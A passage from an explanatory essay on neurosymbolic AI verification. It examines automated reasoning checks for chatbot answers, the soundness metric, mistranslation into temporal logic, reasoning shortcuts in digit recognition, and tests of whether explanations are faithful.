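First, a language model turns the policy into a list of variables and rules. One rule might be that admission in the low season is 75% of the base fee. Experts can inspect, test and correct the rules. When the chatbot answers a question, three language models separately translate the question and answer into logic. A program called a solver compares the three translations, and by default the service continues only if all three agree. The solver then works out whether the answer follows from the rules, contradicts them, or could be true or false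 depending on information missing from the question and answer.

One of the paper's examples is a park that charges $50, or 75% of that in the low season. Seniors get 40% off but pay a $10 processing fee. Visitors can buy credits worth $1 for 60 cents each, in packs of five, and use them for up to half of the admission price, but then the discount is only 25%. A 10% tax applies to "the final expense". A senior with $35.40 asks about visiting in the low season, and the chatbot answers that this is not enough.

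| | Without credits | With 15 credits |
|---|---|---|
| Low-season fee | $37.50 | $37.50 |
| After the discount | $22.50 | $28.13 |
| With the processing fee | $32.50 | $38.13 |
| What the visitor spends before tax | $32.50 | $9.00 for the credits + $23.13 = $32.13 |
| With tax | $35.75 | $35.34 |

The visitor can get in by buying credits. Two language models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, accepted the chatbot's wrong answer because they assumed credits would make the visit more expensive. The solver found the cheaper way to pay, and ARc did not approve the chatbot's answer.

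But the result depends on how the language models translated "the final expense", which they treated as the $32.13 that the visitor spends. If the park taxes the full price of $38.13 instead, the visit costs $35.94 with credits, and the chatbot was right. The solver can't determine which amount the park meant. Agreement among the three language models doesn't guarantee the right meaning either, because all three could make the same mistake.

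### What 99.4% soundness means

An and colleagues tested ARc on 563 answers to questions about public documents, 377 of them correct. The service judged each answer three times, which made 1,689 decisions. Nobody had corrected the rules by hand. The researchers define soundness as

soundness = 1 − wrong approvals / all decisions

ARc wrongly approved 10 answers, so its soundness was 1 − 10/1,689, or 99.4%. The table compares ARc with language models that judged the answers directly. "Wrong" answers include those that left out a necessary condition.

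| Method | Correct answers approved, of 1,131 | Wrong answers approved, of 558 | Soundness | Approvals that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARc, three translations must agree | 169 | 10 | 99.4% | 5.6% |
| ARc, one translation | 317 | 27 | 98.4% | 7.8% |
| Three language models must agree | 366 | 30 | 98.2% | 7.6% |
| One language model with extended thinking | 622 | 49 | 97.1% | 7.3% |
| Approving nothing | 0 | 0 | 100% | – |

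The last row, which is not from the paper, shows the weakness of this measure. The researchers acknowledge that a system can score high on soundness by approving very little. ARc withheld approval in 1,510 cases, or 89%, including 962 in which the answer was correct. In some of these it judged the answer wrong, and in others it could not decide or could not translate the text. The published results don't show how many were undecided.

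The last column would matter more to a customer who receives an approved answer. One in 18 of ARc's approvals was wrong, compared with about one in 14 for a single language model that approved almost four times as many correct answers. The logic helped, but by much less than a reader would expect from the 99.4% figure. The solver presumably made no errors, so the wrong approvals probably came from the translation into logic.

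An and colleagues reply that withholding approval is not a failure, because the chatbot can try again or pass the question to a person. For answers about six businesses' real policies, three rounds of revision with ARc's feedback raised the share of approved answers from 9% to 46%. But ARc also did the approving, so some of the gain may come from answers that it wrongly approved, as happens when translation developers optimize for an automatic score. The results are more reassuring for the 14 questions in the test set that the documents don't answer. After up to ten rounds of revision, ARc approved an answer to only one of them, while the other methods approved answers to between 9 and 14.

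Human correction made a large difference in a small test on Ryanair's refund policy.

| | Correct answers approved, of 44 | Wrong answers approved, of 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic translation | 11 | 2 |
| After several hours of human work | 20 | 0 |

(With no wrong approvals in 18 cases, the true rate could still be as high as 15%.) The people who revised the rules found that the policy was unclear. It allows refunds for flights at least five hours late, but doesn't specify whether passengers who took the flight anyway qualify. They also found errors in the translation. Under one rule, a passenger who didn't travel on a flight that operated gets no refund, but under another, a passenger denied boarding does. The solver exposed this contradiction as soon as somebody asked about it. The policy lists being denied boarding as an exception, but the language model had translated the general rule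 without its exceptions.

Readable rules can still take a long time to read. An and colleagues also translated a 274-page document, which produced 1,467 rules and 1,968 variables. They note that careful inspection gives strong assurance but is hard when large numbers of rules interact, which was also a problem for SYSTRAN's developers.

Some systems use the rules without the solver. Akinfaderin and Subramanian (2026), in *VERAFI*, use the same service to write accounting rules in logic, then put them in a language model's prompt as guidance. This raised the share of correct answers to financial questions by 4.3 percentage points, to 94.7%. Although the "V" in VERAFI stands for "Verified", nothing checks the final answer against the rules, and the model can ignore them.

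### A valid formula with the wrong meaning

Engineers often write requirements for machines in temporal logic, which describes what must happen over time. The sentence "When the alarm sounds, the pump must stop" has at least three possible translations into temporal logic.

| Meaning of the formula | Pump stops one step later | Pump stops an hour later |
|---|---|---|
| Whenever the alarm sounds, the pump stops at that moment | Not allowed | Not allowed |
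| Whenever the alarm sounds, the pump stops by the next step | Allowed | Not allowed |
| Whenever the alarm sounds, the pump stops at some point | Allowed | Allowed |

All three formulas are grammatical and free of contradictions. If an engineer wanted the second and the language model wrote the third, a verifier could correctly prove that a pump is safe even though it keeps running for an hour.

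*NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) describes a system that translates requirements into temporal logic, runs two formal checks on each formula and labels it "verified" if it passes. The checker works only with formulas, so it can't compare a formula with the English sentence it came from. McDermott's warning about names applies to "verified" here, as it does in VERAFI.

*NeuroSTAR* (2026) finds errors by comparing several translations of the same sentence. Each generator translates the sentence into a formula, which the system converts into an automaton, a simple machine that accepts only the permitted sequences of events. If one automaton accepts a sequence in which a pump stops an hour later and another rejects it, the system uses that difference to steer the generators towards a common formula.

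Before testing this, the researchers checked the existing test sets, which pair English sentences with supposedly correct formulas, and removed 48.43% of the data because of ambiguities and inconsistencies. On the two strictest sets that remained, their system got 96.4% and 100% of the formulas right, so it still made some errors on sentences chosen for their clarity. The system had more trouble with driving law, mainly because the available vocabulary of basic facts didn't match what the law refers to. ARc has a similar problem when its rules lack a variable for something in the chatbot's answer.

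Other systems translate the formula back into English and compare the result with the original sentence. As in the Owens Valley Paiute system, this check can miss a mistake if the translation back makes a matching one. *FOL-Proof* (2026) describes a check that doesn't depend on a language model's judgement. Fixed linguistic rules derive the logical readings that the English sentence allows, and a solver tests whether the language model's formula is equivalent to one of them. Hand-written language rules thus have a new use in checking a learned translator. The check presumably works only for sentences that the rules cover, a limit that METEO's grammar also had.

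Software developers face the same gap when they verify a program. *Neuro-Formal Verification* (2026) describes a method in which AI agents translate both the program and the developer's description of what it should do into languages suited to formal proof. The paper warns against treating this as end-to-end verification of the original program, partly because not all the translations have been formally confirmed. The proof applies to the translated program, which may behave differently from the original.

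### Right sums from wrong digits

A reasoning shortcut occurs when a network satisfies every rule but its symbols mean the wrong thing, as with the warehouse detector and the orange vests. Emanuele Marconato and colleagues analysed the problem in 2023.

Suppose a neural network identifies the handwritten digits in two pictures, and an ordinary program adds them. The developers train the network using only whether the sum is right, not which digits the pictures show. By chance, every training example pairs a 2 or a 4 with a 3 or a 5. The network learns to read 2 as 3, 3 as 2, 4 as 5 and 5 as 4, and every sum in training still comes out right.

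| Digits in the pictures | Correct sum | What the network reads | Program's sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | 5 | 3 and 2 | 5 |
| 2 and 5 | 7 | 3 and 4 | 7 |
| 4 and 3 | 7 | 5 and 2 | 7 |
| 4 and 5 | 9 | 5 and 4 | 9 |
| 2 and 4 (not in training) | 6 | 3 and 5 | 8 |

The network gets all four training sums right and doesn't read a single digit correctly. In general, it can read each even digit as *t* too high and each odd digit as *t* too low, because

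(even + *t*) + (odd − *t*) = even + odd

If the readings have to be digits from 0 to 9, *t* can be any whole number from −2 to 3. That gives six ways to read the pictures, and all six fit the training sums, though only one is correct. Testing the network on a million more pairs of the same kind wouldn't reveal the problem, and neither would a valid proof that the program adds correctly.

Researchers have proposed several remedies.

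| Remedy | Effect in this example | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| More varied training pairs | Adding 2 + 4 = 6 leaves only the correct reading | Somebody has to know which combinations are missing |
| Labels for some of the digits | Labelling the 2s leaves only the correct reading | Somebody has to choose the right symbols and label them |
| A second task, such as multiplication | 2 × 5 is 10, but 3 × 4 is 12, so the swap fails | Developers need a second task with known answers, and some errors survive (2 × 3 = 3 × 2) |
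| Making the network redraw each picture from its symbol | The network can't read two different digits as the same one | It can still swap them, because it can learn to draw a 2 for the symbol "3" |
| Training several networks to find different readings | The networks disagree about the 2s, which warns the developers | The disagreement doesn't show which reading is right |

Addition makes the first two remedies look easier than they are, because a few lines of algebra show exactly which examples would help. Nobody has similar equations for everything a camera might see. Marconato and colleagues concluded that shortcuts are difficult to deal with and cast doubt on how far people can trust or interpret existing neurosymbolic systems.

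In one of their examples, a self-driving car has to stop for red lights and for pedestrians. Its network could confuse the two and the car would still stop every time. Suppose the developers then reuse the network in an ambulance, with a new rule that it may pass a red light in an emergency if nobody is in the way. If the network reports a pedestrian as a red light, the ambulance follows its rule and drives on. The developers changed one readable rule, as advocates of neurosymbolic AI hope people will do, but the symbols in the rule didn't mean what the developers thought.

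### Verifying a whole machine

A robot or vehicle has to turn images into symbols, reason about them and then turn the result into movement, and it can lose information at each step. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) argue that a model's good test scores therefore don't show that the whole machine is safe. They also think that large models are hard to specify and that formally verifying them is hard to scale up. They propose putting verified components around the models instead, including a backup controller like the one in the Simplex architecture. Their paper is a research agenda and doesn't show that the approach works.

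Zheng and colleagues want each learned component to have a contract that states the conditions under which it should work and what its output should then be like. The component should also be able to report "unknown". The warehouse cart could stop whenever its detector reports a person or "unknown". But the detector would have to estimate whether an image is unfamiliar, and it may be wrong with high confidence. The researchers accept that uncertainty in perception carries over into the symbols, and they don't want engineers to treat those symbols as unquestionable facts.

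*Embodied Neuro-symbolic AI* (Wickramarachchi, Francis and Oltramari, 2026) describes a proposed design for a factory robot that fastens screws. A planning program lists the robot's actions and checks them against rules before the robot moves. For example, the screw's thread must match the hole, and the turning force must stay below 0.6 newton-metres.

| Fact | Source | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
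| The object is a screw | Camera and learned model | 0.93 |
| The screw has an M3 thread | Camera and learned model | 0.70 |
| The tool is a Phillips screwdriver | Camera and learned model | 0.82 |
| The hole has an M3 thread | Design files | 1.00 |

The planner can prove that an M3 screw fits an M3 hole. But if the confidence scores are accurate probabilities, there is a 30% chance that the screw isn't M3. If the errors are also independent, the thread size and the tool are both right only 57% of the time. The limit on turning force is safer because the program looks it up in the hole's design data without using the camera.

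The planner could refuse to act on doubtful facts. With a minimum confidence of 0.9, it would reject the thread size, and the robot would have to look again or get help. With a minimum of 0.6, the robot would carry on. Logic doesn't determine which minimum the engineers should choose. The robot is also designed to monitor resistance as it works. If the resistance rises too quickly, it reverses the screw and tries again, which could catch a mismatched thread that was missed in the proof.

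### Does anyone test the explanations?

A neurosymbolic system can often print the rules or symbols behind a decision. Such an explanation is faithful if it describes what the system did, rather than only sounding convincing. *Symbols and Neurons*, a 2026 review by Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, covers 273 studies of symbolic explanations for neural networks, published between January 2017 and June 2025.

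| What the researchers did | Studies |
|---|---|
| Extracted rules or other symbols from a trained network | 79 |
| Built symbolic knowledge into the training | 71 |
| Designed a system with both neural and symbolic parts | 123 |

The studies tested their explanations in such different ways that their results are hard to compare. Many researchers promise explanations that people can use, but few of the studies tested them on people, so there is little evidence that people can use them. Stan and colleagues recommend that researchers report faithfulness along with accuracy, and test with users or auditors when the stakes are high. They say it is still an open problem to measure on a large scale whether an explanation shows the real cause of an output.

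An explanation can be faithful to what a program did and still be false. When the digit network is shown a 2 and a 3, it labels them 3 and 2, and the program's explanation for its answer of 5 is that it added 3 and 2. The program did add those numbers, so the explanation would pass any test of faithfulness. An auditor would find the error only by looking at the pictures.
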